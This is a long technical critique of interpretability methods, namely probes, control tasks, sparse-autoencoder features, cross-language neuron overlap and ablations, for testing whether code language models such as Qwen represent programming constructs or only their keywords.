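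## Running the test on trained classifiers and sparse-autoencoder features

The neuron masks miss weak signals spread over many neurons. A linear probe can detect them because it combines all the neurons in a layer. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b without changing the language model. The probe classifies the input as a concept prompt if the score is positive, and as a checker prompt otherwise.

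### Probes that are right 98% of the time

At each of Qwen's 28 layers, Wilam trained a logistic-regression probe of this kind for each of the 24 Python constructs that have keywords. Accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at every layer. The probes were accurate even for constructs with very few concept-only neurons, so Wilam concludes that Qwen represents these too, but in neurons whose activations stay below the threshold of 0.5.

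Wilam also checked whether constructs with similar probes have similar masks. Probe similarity was the cosine similarity between the weights that two probes give to the neurons, and mask similarity was the overlap between two masks' concept-only neurons. Across the 276 pairs of constructs, the correlation between the two measures was highest at layer 20, where it reached 0.645. One measure therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other, and Wilam attributes the disagreement to the weak neurons that the masks leave out.

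The probes may instead detect quotation marks, comment signs and other surface cues. This is compatible with part of Wilam's explanation, because the weak neurons could carry information about quotation marks. Training a probe only on neurons that never exceed 0.5 would show whether weak neurons are enough to separate the prompts, but not what those neurons respond to. The correlation of 0.645 doesn't help much either, since constructs whose prompts have similar layouts could have similar probes as well as similar masks.

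Surface cues alone can make a classifier accurate. Suppose there are 50 concept prompts for the for loop, all ending in a function call and therefore a closing parenthesis, and 50 checker prompts divided equally among Wilam's five categories. Of the checker prompts, only the ten printed strings end in a closing parenthesis. A classifier that used only the last token would be right 90% of the time. If it also detected a quotation mark just before the parenthesis, it would classify nearly all the rest correctly.

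Qwen's first layer has access to this information, because the last token is its direct input and its attention block can already use earlier tokens. A model could conceivably recognise some constructs this early, but if the probes measured how well Qwen represents the syntax, I would expect their scores to improve noticeably with depth. Instead, the scores start near the maximum and stay there. The later layers may still represent loops, since a probe that can succeed using quotation marks doesn't have to rely on that representation.

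The paper also omits two details needed to interpret the accuracy figures. The first is the number of prompts in each class. If there were 1,500 concept prompts and 50 checker prompts, a classifier that always answered "concept" would be right 96.8% of the time. Averaging the accuracy on the two classes would avoid this problem. The second is whether Wilam tested the probes on prompts held out from training. A layer of Qwen has a few thousand numbers per position, so a linear probe can usually fit 100 training prompts perfectly, even with random labels.

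We can also test the `for` probe on the `while` prompts. A probe that detects for loops should reject both a real while loop and the string `"wait a while"`. If it accepts the loop and rejects the string, it is probably distinguishing block statements from short lines of text. We could then add while loops to the probe's negative examples and see whether it still works.

### What the list of tokens gives away

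We can measure the surface cues by training a classifier that doesn't use the language model. Its input is how many times each token occurs in the prompt, without the token order. If this classifier is also right 98% of the time, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that Qwen represents any syntax.

I expect it would do well on prompts like Wilam's, because a for loop contains `in` and a colon, while most of the checker examples contain neither. The builtins in the concept prompts would help it too.

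Matched prompts, such as `for x in rows: y = table["x"]` and `y: table = ["x" for x in rows]`, are much harder for a baseline classifier that only counts tokens. If the tokenizer splits both lines into the same tokens, their counts are identical and the classifier can only guess. A probe that separates these lines must be using token order, but it may only be using whether `for` comes first, so the next baseline should also count pairs of adjacent tokens.

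### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from memorisation. Its example task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using any information the model encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

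The control task has two steps:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might become an adjective.
2. Relabel the whole text accordingly and train a new probe of the same type on it.

The control task's labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise which word has which label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control has a selectivity of only 2 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

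*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this kind of control task doesn't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words.

This objection is even more serious for a divergence test. Both sets of prompts contain the word "for", so a random label for that word would be the same in both. The random labels have to follow the suspected cue instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different problem. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a successful answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do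 well just by recognising the position. The study uses two controls:

- The origin control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A real probe that does better than this control must be detecting something other than position.

All 50 main probes scored higher than the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

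For code, the controls can use the final token in place of position. One control would give each final token a random label, and the other would shuffle the labels "concept" and "checker" among prompts with the same final token. The second control works only if some concept prompts and checker prompts end in the same token. If every prompt that ends in a quotation mark is a checker prompt, shuffling the labels in that group changes nothing. An advantage of zero would then mean that we couldn't answer the question with these prompts and would need to write better ones.

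### Probes for the roles of tokens

Some earlier probes of code models dealt with part of this problem through the choice of labels. Ma and colleagues designed a tagging task, with 36 labels for Java and 33 for C and C++, in which a token's label depends on its position in the syntax tree. A parenthesis around an if condition is labeled "parenthesized expression", while one after a method name is labeled "argument list". A probe that used only the token's spelling would mislabel one of them.

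The neighbouring token may be enough, though. A parenthesis after `if` opens a condition, and one after a name usually opens a list of arguments. The probe was also a small neural network, the type that Hewitt and Liang found less selective.

Java's `for` would be a better test. The language has two kinds of for loop, one with a counter and one that goes through a collection, and the list of labels has an entry for each:

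```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { }
for (String name : names) { }
```

Both kinds of loop start with the same keyword and parenthesis. CodeBERT can use text on both sides of a token, so its vector for `for` could reflect which kind of loop follows. StarCoder and CodeLlama process text from left to right, so their vectors for the two `for` tokens are identical if the preceding code is the same. The published scores are averages over all the labels, so they don't show how well any model did on these two.

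In the keyword task of *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes (2023) instead prevented memorisation by training and testing the probe on different words. The probe sorted Java's keywords, operators and symbols into ten classes, such as modifiers, flow control and arithmetic operators. It might, for example, learn the class of primitive types from `int` and `double` and then have to recognise `float` and `short`. They compared eight code models with the English model BERT.

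Guessing would score 10%, while BERT scored 54.0% and CodeReviewer, the best code model, scored 79.2%. So the vectors contain information about classes of keywords, not just individual spellings. But this task can't separate a keyword from its construct, because every keyword was in its normal role and the researchers had removed all comments. `for`, `if` and `return` also belonged to the same class, so the probe didn't have to distinguish between their constructs. Scores peaked at the first layer, which suggests that much of the information comes from the words themselves.

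Three of their other tasks are closer to a divergence test. In each, the probe had to tell intact Java methods from damaged ones, so guessing gives 50%:

| How the researchers damaged the method | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped two neighbouring tokens | 51.4% | 71.2% (CodeBERT) |
| Replaced a keyword with a random one | 62.4% | 64.3% (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Replaced a keyword with one of the same class | 61.5% | 65.0% (CodeT5) |

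Swapping two tokens leaves the list of tokens almost unchanged, so a classifier given only the list should score close to chance. CodeBERT's score of 71.2% is therefore decent evidence that it uses information about token order. GraphCodeBERT scored 69.4%, but the other six code models scored between 50.1% and 54.8%.

Replacing `int` with `for` puts the keyword where a `for` loop can't occur, so a model that checks whether keywords fit their context should detect the change. But six of the eight code models did worse than BERT on the random replacements.

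These tasks are hard because the probe usually gets a single vector summarising a whole method, and one wrong word may barely change that vector. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 223 million parameters. We therefore can't compare these scores directly with Wilam's 98%, but they show that probes can score much lower when the easily detected differences between the two classes are gone.

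### Clusters of token vectors

A probe tests only for the distinction its labels define. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues instead grouped tokens without using labels. They used K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the vectors of individual tokens in three code models into 350 groups. They then compared each group with the syntax tree and counted it as aligned if at least 90% of its tokens shared a syntactic label.

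Grouping can help with ambiguous symbols. If a particular `<` is in a group with `>`, `==` and `!=`, the model is probably treating it as a comparison. In one example, the group showed that `<` was part of `<?`, which opens a block of PHP code.

In CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 groups were aligned, but they covered only half of the available labels. A group can be aligned merely because its tokens are the same word. For example, if a group consists entirely of the word `while` in real loops, all its tokens have the same role. Spelling affects the grouping, since about a third of the groups in CodeBERT's last layer consisted mostly of tokens with a common prefix.

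The researchers also edited the programs and measured how much the groups changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. Renaming variables, which doesn't change the syntax, gave a score of 0.32, so the groups are clearly not based on syntax alone. Replacing switch statements with if statements, which changes the constructs, gave 0.30. A typical program has far more names than switch statements, so we shouldn't conclude from these scores that names matter more than constructs.

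To use this method as a divergence test, researchers would have to add strings, comments and docstrings that contain the keyword, then check whether the keyword tokens inside them join the same groups as the real keywords. They would also have to change the list of tokens. Sharma and colleagues dropped every token that occurred more than 15,000 times, because tokens like `int` and `;` dominated the groups, and this may well have removed common keywords such as `for`.

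### Testing a feature labelled "for loops"

Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features, also start without labels. They address the problem that a single neuron is often active in several unrelated situations, perhaps because the model represents more features than it has neurons. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), training an autoencoder on activations x minimises

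‖x − decode(encode(x))‖² + λ‖encode(x)‖₁

The first term is the error in reconstructing x from the features, encode(x). The second penalizes the total size of the features, so most of them are zero on any given input. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Researchers usually score a feature's description by how well it predicts the feature's activations on new text (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*). On ordinary code, the descriptions "for loops" and "the word 'for' at the start of a line" would get almost the same score.

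Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show that a high score can be misleading. They tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, randomly sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. To find missed cases, they generated words that fit the description and checked whether the neuron was active on them. To find false alarms, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the description.

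On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the inputs that fit its description, and only 50% of the inputs that activated it fit the description. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Descriptions with higher original scores did no better within this sample (the correlation was −0.1).

The original scores used ten passages for each neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a feature has the label "break statements", and 1% of random passages contain "break" in some other role. The probability that five random passages include at least one of these is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. In the other 95% of cases, the score can't distinguish a feature that responds to the statement from one that responds to the word.

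So we have to choose the difficult inputs deliberately. Here is what a test of a feature labelled "for loops" might find, with invented numbers:

| Input | Prompts | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with one variable: `for row in rows:` | 40 | 40 |
| Loop with two variables: `for key, row in pairs:` | 10 | 2 |
| List comprehension with one variable | 20 | 18 |
| Docstring that quotes a loop with one variable | 20 | 15 |
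| While loop | 20 | 1 |
| Comment with an English "for" | 20 | 0 |

The feature is active on 42 of the 50 loops (84%), but only 42 of the 76 inputs that activate it (55%) are loops. A better label would be "the word 'for', one name, then `in`". Of the 80 inputs that fit this description, 73 activate the feature, and only 3 other inputs do. The new label then needs to be tested on new prompts, because we chose it to fit these.

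The 55% figure depends on how many near misses we include. If we tested the same feature on 50 loops and 5 comprehensions, about 90% of the inputs that activated it would be loops. Reporting each row is therefore better than reporting a single score.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, apply a similar idea to ordinary text. They argue that existing feature explanations are often too broad, and test them on sentences that don't fit the explanation but resemble ones that do. In the for-loop case, a comprehension is a close negative example, while `total = price + tax` is so different that almost any explanation would pass a test that used it.

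In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical analysis to explain why sparse autoencoders may favour surface cues. The sparsity penalty can preserve a simple, stable correlate of a behaviour while suppressing the parts that vary. In code, the word "for" is the same in every `for` loop, whereas the variable, the collection and the body change. The feature that best separates concept prompts from checker prompts may therefore just be the best detector of a cue.

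The same paper tests features by inserting suspected cue tokens into text and by having a language model look for counterexamples. Both methods would work well for code. We could add the comment `# for x in rows` to a program without loops and see whether the feature activates, or ask a language model to write unusual loops that leave it inactive. Python's parser can confirm whether each program contains a loop. Huang and colleagues had no such tool for English, so they checked their generated sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

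If no feature passes, the model may still represent loops, because autoencoders can miss most of the true features, as Korznikov and colleagues found. A probe on matched prompts could find the missing feature, but we couldn't assume that the neurons it used were more informative than others in the layer. Huang and colleagues' probes on 16 neurons with relevant descriptions scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, while probes on 16 random neurons from the same layer scored 0.69.

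## Keeping the construct and changing its keyword

Prompts that contain the keyword without the construct are only half of a divergence test. They reveal a neuron that responds to the word "while" wherever it occurs, but not one that responds to it only outside strings, comments and longer names. The second neuron would be active on real while loops and inactive on all five kinds of checker prompt in Wilam's May study, so it would count as concept-only even though it depends on the word.

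List comprehensions can expose such a neuron for `for`, but keywords like `while` have no second role to test. For them we need the other half of the test, which keeps the construct and removes the keyword. A neuron that represents the construct should stay active.

### Ways to take the keyword away

One option is to write the same computation with a different construct. This program prints every member of `rows`, just as `for row in rows: print(row)` does:

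```python
members = iter(rows)
while True:
    try:
        row = next(members)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    print(row)
```

A loop written with `iter` and `next` is close to what Python does when it runs a for loop. `iter` creates an object that supplies the members one at a time, and `next` retrieves each one until none are left. The program has a variable, a collection and a body, but doesn't contain the word "for". If a supposed for-loop neuron is active here, it responds to more than that word. If it is inactive, we learn little, because it may still represent for loops specifically rather than the keyword.

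A neuron that is active on both versions could also be responding to either of two words, "for" and "while". Recursion, in which a function calls itself, avoids both:

```python
def show(rows):
    if rows:
        print(rows[0])
        show(rows[1:])
```

Changing the last line to `log(rows[1:])` ends the repetition by replacing only one name, so the changed program is a good control. A neuron that is active on all three repeating programs but not on the control probably responds to repetition, which is a broader concept than the for loop.

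Another option is to translate the code into a language with a different keyword. Rust, for example, defines functions with `fn` where Python uses `def`. The translation should share few other words with the original. Kargaran and colleagues used 581 snippets in seven languages to measure how often a snippet's vector was more similar to its translation's vector than to any other snippet's. In the second-to-last layer, this happened about 90% of the time on average. But the translations usually kept the same variable names, so the models could have matched many of them by name.

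The third option is to change the keyword by a rule stated in the prompt. We could introduce a new word for `for`, or tell the model that `for` and `if` have exchanged meanings. The exchange works unusually well in Python because `if x in rows:` is also a legal line, which checks whether `x` is in the collection:

| Line | Under the usual rule | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| `for x in rows: f(x)` | for loop | if statement |
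| `if x in rows: f(x)` | if statement | for loop |

A neuron that responds to the word "for" should be active on the first line under both rules. One that responds to the loop should be active on the first line under the usual rule and on the second line under the new one. A neuron that only responds to the text of the new rule would be active on both lines in the right-hand column, so it wouldn't look like either of the others.

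### Neurons shared between Python and Rust

In the July study, Wilam used the second option. The study compares the concept-only neurons for seven roles that both Python and Rust have, such as iteration and function definition. For each role, Wilam pooled the concept-only neurons of the relevant constructs in each language, then divided the number of neurons in both pools by the size of the smaller pool. These are the results, averaged over the layers:

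| Role | Python | Rust | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | `for`, `while` | `for`, `while` | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | `if` | `if` | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| Return | `return` | `return` | 50.3% | 17.7% |
| Loop control | `break`, `continue` | `break`, `continue` | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Type definition | `class` | `struct`, `enum` | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Module import | `import` | `use` | 25.0% | 12.9% |
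| Function definition | `def` | `fn` | 14.9% | 3.8% |

Wilam counts a role as shared if the figure is above 10%. All seven roles pass in DeepSeek and six pass in Qwen. The average figure is 1.94 times as high in DeepSeek as in Qwen.

The paper pairs `def` with `fn` and elsewhere compares `import` with `use`, but it doesn't list every keyword in the pools. The other keywords in the table are the obvious ones for each role, and some pools may contain more, such as Rust's `loop`.

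Whether the two languages spell the keyword the same way still seems to matter after removing the checker mask, which suggests that this didn't remove all the neurons that depend on the keyword. In DeepSeek, the four roles with the same keywords average 47%, against 28% for the three with different keywords. In Qwen, the averages are 27% and 10%. Type definition is the least certain pairing, because both languages also have a `type` keyword for giving a type a new name. If that role is moved to the same-keyword group, the gap remains, at 46% against 20% in DeepSeek and 24% against 8% in Qwen.

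A neuron that responds to "while" only in live code would produce this pattern. Because both languages use the same word, the neuron would count as concept-only in both, and therefore as shared. A similar neuron for `def` would not respond in Rust, which doesn't use that keyword. So the gap suggests that some concept-only neurons still respond to the keyword.

Wilam instead attributes the low figure for functions in Qwen to `def` and `fn` looking too different, since Python marks the body by indentation and Rust by braces. But loops and if statements differ in the same way and share far more neurons, so layout can't explain why functions share fewer, whereas the keyword could.

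However, seven pairs are too few to establish that the keyword is responsible. There are 35 ways to choose three roles out of seven. In Qwen, the three roles with different keywords have the three lowest figures, which would happen by chance in 1 of the 35 cases (2.9%). In DeepSeek, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance in 2 of the 35 (5.7%). Both models received prompts for the same constructs, so these aren't two independent results.

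The larger problem is that the four roles with shared keywords all concern control flow, while the other three define things or bring them into the program. Models might simply share more neurons between languages for control flow. Two additions to the study would help to separate these explanations:

- Compare Python's `while` with Rust's `loop`, which repeats its body until something stops it. Both are control flow, but the keywords differ. Wilam has already measured both.
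- Compare Python's functions with those of Ruby and JavaScript. Ruby also uses `def`, and JavaScript uses `function`, so the role stays the same while the spelling changes.

We also don't know how much sharing to expect by chance. If one pool contains 10% of a layer's neurons, a random set of neurons will share 10% with it on average, and 10% is Wilam's threshold for a role to pass. The sets vary a lot in size. In Qwen, at layers between 19 and 21, Wilam reports 362 concept-only neurons for `break` and 299 for `while`, but 86 for function definitions and 72 for `import`. The roles with shared keywords may therefore share more neurons partly because their pools are larger.

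Mismatched pairs would provide a baseline. We can compare the Python neurons for iteration with the Rust neurons for imports, and so on for all 42 mismatched combinations of the seven roles. If the Python iteration neurons share 34% with the Rust iteration neurons but also 30% with the Rust import neurons, most of the 34% is not specific to iteration. The released data in Wilam's *Atlas2x2* includes lists of the concept-only neurons for each language and model, so the comparison requires no new measurements.

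### Running programs under changed rules

Other researchers have changed the rules of a language and looked at models' answers instead of their activations. An early example, *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), swapped Python builtins. After the line `len, print = print, len`, calling `print` on a list returns its length. The language models tested didn't recognise such swaps, and larger models did worse. But a builtin is an ordinary name, so the test shows whether a model can follow a change in what a name refers to, and doesn't involve a syntactic construct.

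Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested 11 models on C\*, a small language that resembles C. The prompt contained a program and complete rules for what each part of the language does, and the model had to give the final values of the variables. The researchers then changed the rules in two ways. "KeywordSwap" exchanges the meanings of pairs of operators, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than", but despite its name it leaves the meanings of all keywords unchanged. "KeywordObf" replaces both the operators and keywords such as `while`, `if` and `break` with unfamiliar letters from the Caucasian Albanian script.

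The table gives accuracy on 162 short programs written by people. In each cell, the first figure is for rules in K framework notation and the second is for small-step semantics, which divides execution into finer steps.

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% and 99% | 97% and 98% | 94% and 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% and 100% | 79% and 79% | 94% and 99% |
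| o3-mini | 100% and 100% | 41% and 63% | 84% and 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% and 98% | 71% and 7% | 82% and 86% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% and 95% | 21% and 3% | 72% and 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with written reasoning | 75% and 77% | 3% and 2% | 56% and 48% |

The last column is the relevant one for constructs because it is the only one where the keyword changes. At least half of these programs contain a loop, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have executed many loops correctly without seeing the word "while". This is good evidence that the model can handle a loop without its usual keyword, but not that it used the stated rules to identify the loop. In C\*, every if statement has an else branch, so a condition followed by a single block in braces has to be a while loop, whatever symbol comes before it.

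Success was also limited to fairly short programs. On automatically generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini's accuracy with the K rules was 69% under the usual rules, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped operators.

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a simpler task in the same language. The models had to decide whether a program was valid and, if not, name the rule it broke. The researchers made five broken versions of each of 491 valid programs. The errors were `break` outside a loop, `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, modulo by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. They also chose new symbols that are one token each. In the earlier study, the Caucasian Albanian letters had raised the median length of the short programs from 81 to 142 tokens, which might have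 made the task harder for reasons unrelated to meaning.

These are some of the results on the short programs, again for the two notations. Guessing scores between 16% and 18%.

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% and 98% | 77% and 71% | 98% and 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, with written reasoning | 99% and 99% | 79% and 78% | 91% and 89% |
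| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with written reasoning | 99% and 97% | 81% and 78% | 72% and 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with written reasoning | 69% and 71% | 49% and 46% | 32% and 26% |

A model can only detect a `break` outside a loop by working out where the loops are. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 98% with the K rules and new symbols, in programs that contained neither "break" nor "while". The six kinds of program are equally common, so it found at least 85% of the misplaced `break` statements even if all its mistakes were on them.

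Most models did worse than this. Across all the models, new symbols reduced accuracy on misplaced `break` and `continue` statements more than on arithmetic errors and undeclared variables. Some of these failures may be less serious than they seem, because Marinov and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it cites the wrong rule. Given a five-line program with a misplaced `continue`, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B correctly called it invalid but cited the rule for `break`.

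The model in the last row is from the same family and is the same size as the one in Wilam's July study. Without written reasoning, its accuracy with new symbols was even lower, at 6% and 21%, although it also reached only 45% and 55% under the usual rules. So whatever its concept-only neurons represent, the model couldn't reliably apply it to new symbols. The task also requires the model to use a long list of formal rules, and it could have failed at that.

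All the models in both tables date from 2025 or earlier. The low scores are therefore poor evidence about what current models can do.

### Failure may come from habit

A model can fail when operators are swapped even if it represents addition and subtraction well. People have a similar difficulty naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. They know both colours, but reading the word is such a strong habit that they answer more slowly and make more mistakes.

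The results of Thimmaiah and colleagues fit this explanation. With the small-step rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 77% with new symbols and 3% with swapped operators. If it had no concept of addition apart from the plus sign, we would expect it to do at least as badly with new symbols as with swapped ones. QwQ 32B got 71% or 7% on the same swapped programs depending on the notation of the rules, and changing the notation wouldn't supply a missing concept.

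The researchers also tested whether the models could read the rules, by asking them to match each formal rule with one of five English descriptions, and the reverse. Most models were almost perfect, even with the swapped rules. In another task, the models had to list the rules that apply while a program's variables stay unchanged. With the K rules, swapping the operators reduced DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's accuracy on this task from 79% to 66%, but from 93% to 21% when it had to work out final values. The tasks are scored differently, but the smaller fall suggests that the model can often follow a swapped rule for a few steps and then returns to the usual meaning in a longer calculation.

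The results of Marinov and colleagues seem to contradict this at first. Across their models, the median loss on short programs was 19 percentage points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols, so the swap was the easier change. But the swap hardly affects their task. It leaves `%` and all the keywords alone, so of the five errors only division by zero directly involves a swapped operator. A model that ignored the swap completely could still be right on about five-sixths of the programs, or 83%. The three strongest models scored between 71% and 81%, so they may not have followed the swapped rules much at all. (Accuracy on division by zero did fall under the swap, as we would expect.)

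We could test the habit explanation by looking at the wrong answers. If a program ends with `total` equal to 4 under the swapped rules and 10 under the usual ones, a model that answers 10 has applied the usual rules correctly. A model without the concept would give answers that fit neither set of rules.

A model that succeeds with a changed keyword can therefore separate the construct from the word. Failure with a swapped keyword is weaker evidence, because the model may have the concept and still follow the habit. This also applies to the exchange of `for` and `if` proposed above, so that test would be worth repeating with an invented word in place of `for`. The model would then have no habit to overcome, though it might not learn the new word from a single rule.

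Written reasoning can also put the keyword back into the model's context. A model that reads an unfamiliar symbol may begin by writing that it means "while", and its answer can then be correct even if it recognises loops only by their keyword. To test internal representations, we should therefore record the activations while the model reads the program, before it writes anything.

### Nonsense words in English and in code

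Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) ran a related test on English in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They tested probes trained to recover the grammatical structure of ordinary sentences on sentences with normal grammar but made-up words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse on the nonsense sentences in every case, though usually still better than simple baselines. Part of what had looked like knowledge of syntax must therefore have come from word meanings or from which words tend to occur together.

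They kept grammatical words such as "the" and "your" in their sentences and replaced mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives. The Python equivalent is renaming `invoice` and `ledger` while leaving `for` in place. Changing the keyword is more like replacing "the" and "your", which removes much of what a reader uses to work out the structure of a nonsense sentence.

The programs with new symbols in the study by Thimmaiah and colleagues do both, because the researchers also replaced meaningful variable names with random strings. Only the numbers, brackets and other punctuation, and the order of the parts remain familiar. We could use the same design with probes by training a probe to find loops in ordinary code, then testing it on code with random names, code with an invented keyword, and code with both. If its accuracy fell only when the keyword changed, the probe would be relying on the word. To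 make sure that it wasn't using the layout instead, the test set should include other constructs with a similar layout, such as if statements that also have an invented keyword.

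## Testing whether the model uses what was found

A neuron can be active on every for loop and inactive wherever the word "for" appears outside a loop, yet have no effect on the model's predictions. Its activation matters only if later layers use it and the prediction changes as a result.

To test whether a model uses a representation found in its activations, we have to change the activations and measure the effect on its predictions, because recording them can't show this. In the May study, Wilam only observed the sparse model, and warned that some concept-only neurons might be by-products that play no part in the model's processing. The July study includes an intervention on Qwen.

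### Setting neurons to zero

The intervention is an ablation, in which Wilam sets a construct's concept-only neurons to zero in one layer and lets the rest of the model run as usual. For one construct, the test goes like this:

1. Ablate the neurons while Qwen processes the concept prompts, and measure how much the log-probability of the target token changes.
2. Do the same on the checker prompts.
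3. Subtract the change on the checker prompts from the change on the concept prompts. The result is Δ.
4. Repeat all this with a random set of equally many neurons.

Wilam defines Δ only briefly, and this is the most natural reading. A negative Δ means the ablation did more harm on the concept prompts. To pass, a construct needs a negative Δ clearly lower than the random set's.

| Construct | Neurons ablated | Layer | Δ, concept-only neurons | Δ, random neurons | Wilam's verdict |
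|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Import` | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | pass |
| `Try` | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | pass |
| `While` | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | pass |
| `Assert` | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | pass |
| `FunctionDef` | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `For` | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| `Break` | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fail |

These effects are small. If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in this field, a Δ of −0.054 multiplies the target's probability by e^−0.054, or 0.947, so ablating the 72 import neurons lowered the probability by about 5% more on import statements than on the checker prompts. If the checker prompts were unaffected, a probability of 50% would have fallen to about 47%. The difference for the `for` loop is 1.5%.

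A small effect from ablation doesn't prove that the neurons are unimportant. The residual stream still contains whatever earlier layers added to it, and later layers can compute the same information again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes how a dormant backup can take over after an ablation, which makes the ablated part seem less important than it was. The backup also looks irrelevant when researchers ablate it alone, because the main part is still working.

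*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives some idea of how large an effect can be. For each of 16 prompts in the style of simple stories, the researchers searched for the neurons that mattered most to the next word. Ablating 20 of them typically left about 12% of the word's original probability, while ablating 11 random neurons left 99.8%. We would expect larger effects here than in Wilam's test, because the search chose neurons separately for each prompt, by how much damage ablating them did. On some prompts, much of the probability remained after ablation even though the same neurons could produce the prediction by themselves, so the model evidently had another way to reach the same word.

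### What the random sets show

`Assert` and `Break` both have a Δ of −0.032, but `Assert` passes because its random set scored +0.004, and `Break` fails because its random set scored −0.066. Wilam attributes the failure to `break` being a rare token that depends on general context, so that ablating any large set of neurons in that layer would do similar harm. But the random sets for `Try` and `While` are also large and come from the same part of the model, and their Δ is positive, so chance seems a simpler explanation.

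Scores varied much more for the larger random sets. With 176 neurons or fewer, the random sets all scored within 0.009 of zero. With 299 or more, they scored +0.042, −0.066 and +0.066, a standard deviation of about 0.07. The scores for `Try` and `While` are less than one standard deviation below the average of these three, so they could easily be noise. The effect for `Import` is six times the largest effect from the four smaller random sets, which makes it the most convincing result in the table.

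Three or four random sets are too few for a good estimate of the noise, and they come from different layers and constructs. Wilam also doesn't say whether each figure comes from one random set or from the average of many. If it is an average, the +0.066 for `Try` is a consistent effect of ablating random neurons rather than noise, and would need an explanation. Drawing a thousand random sets for each construct and reporting the whole distribution would solve both problems.

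### Choosing the layer with the largest effect

Wilam reports each construct at its "peak-effect layer", the one where the ablation had the most effect. This favours the concept-only neurons, because the lowest of their 28 values, one for each of Qwen's layers, is compared with a single value for a random set. If ablation produced only noise, equally strong in every layer, each of the 29 values would be equally likely to be the lowest. The concept-only neurons would then have the lower value with a probability of 28/29, or 97%. They have the lower value for six of Wilam's seven constructs, which is about what noise alone would produce.

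The effect sizes are more informative. The lowest of 28 random values is typically about two standard deviations below the average. For the smaller sets, the standard deviation is about 0.006, so choosing the best layer could by itself produce a Δ of about −0.015. The marginal results for `For` and `FunctionDef` are −0.015 and −0.018. The results for `Import` and `Assert` are well below −0.015, so this choice is unlikely to explain them.

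All seven peaks are in layers 18 to 21, close to where Qwen's concept fractions are highest. Wilam counts this as causal support for the claim that Qwen processes constructs there. Peaks produced by noise spread evenly over the layers would rarely be so close together. But the number of concept-only neurons varies from layer to layer, and ablating more neurons usually does more damage. The peaks may therefore be where the sets of concept-only neurons are largest, even if the neurons there are no more important than others. Ablating the same number of neurons in every layer would distinguish between the two explanations.

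We could fix this as suggested earlier, by using some of the prompts to choose the layer and the rest to test it. Alternatively, we could give each random set the same advantage by ablating random neurons in each of the 28 layers in turn and keeping the lowest score.

### The harm may come from how the neurons were selected

Another objection remains for `Import` and `Assert`. By definition, concept-only neurons have larger activations on the concept prompts than on most of the checker prompts. Setting them to zero is therefore a larger change on the concept prompts, regardless of what the neurons do.

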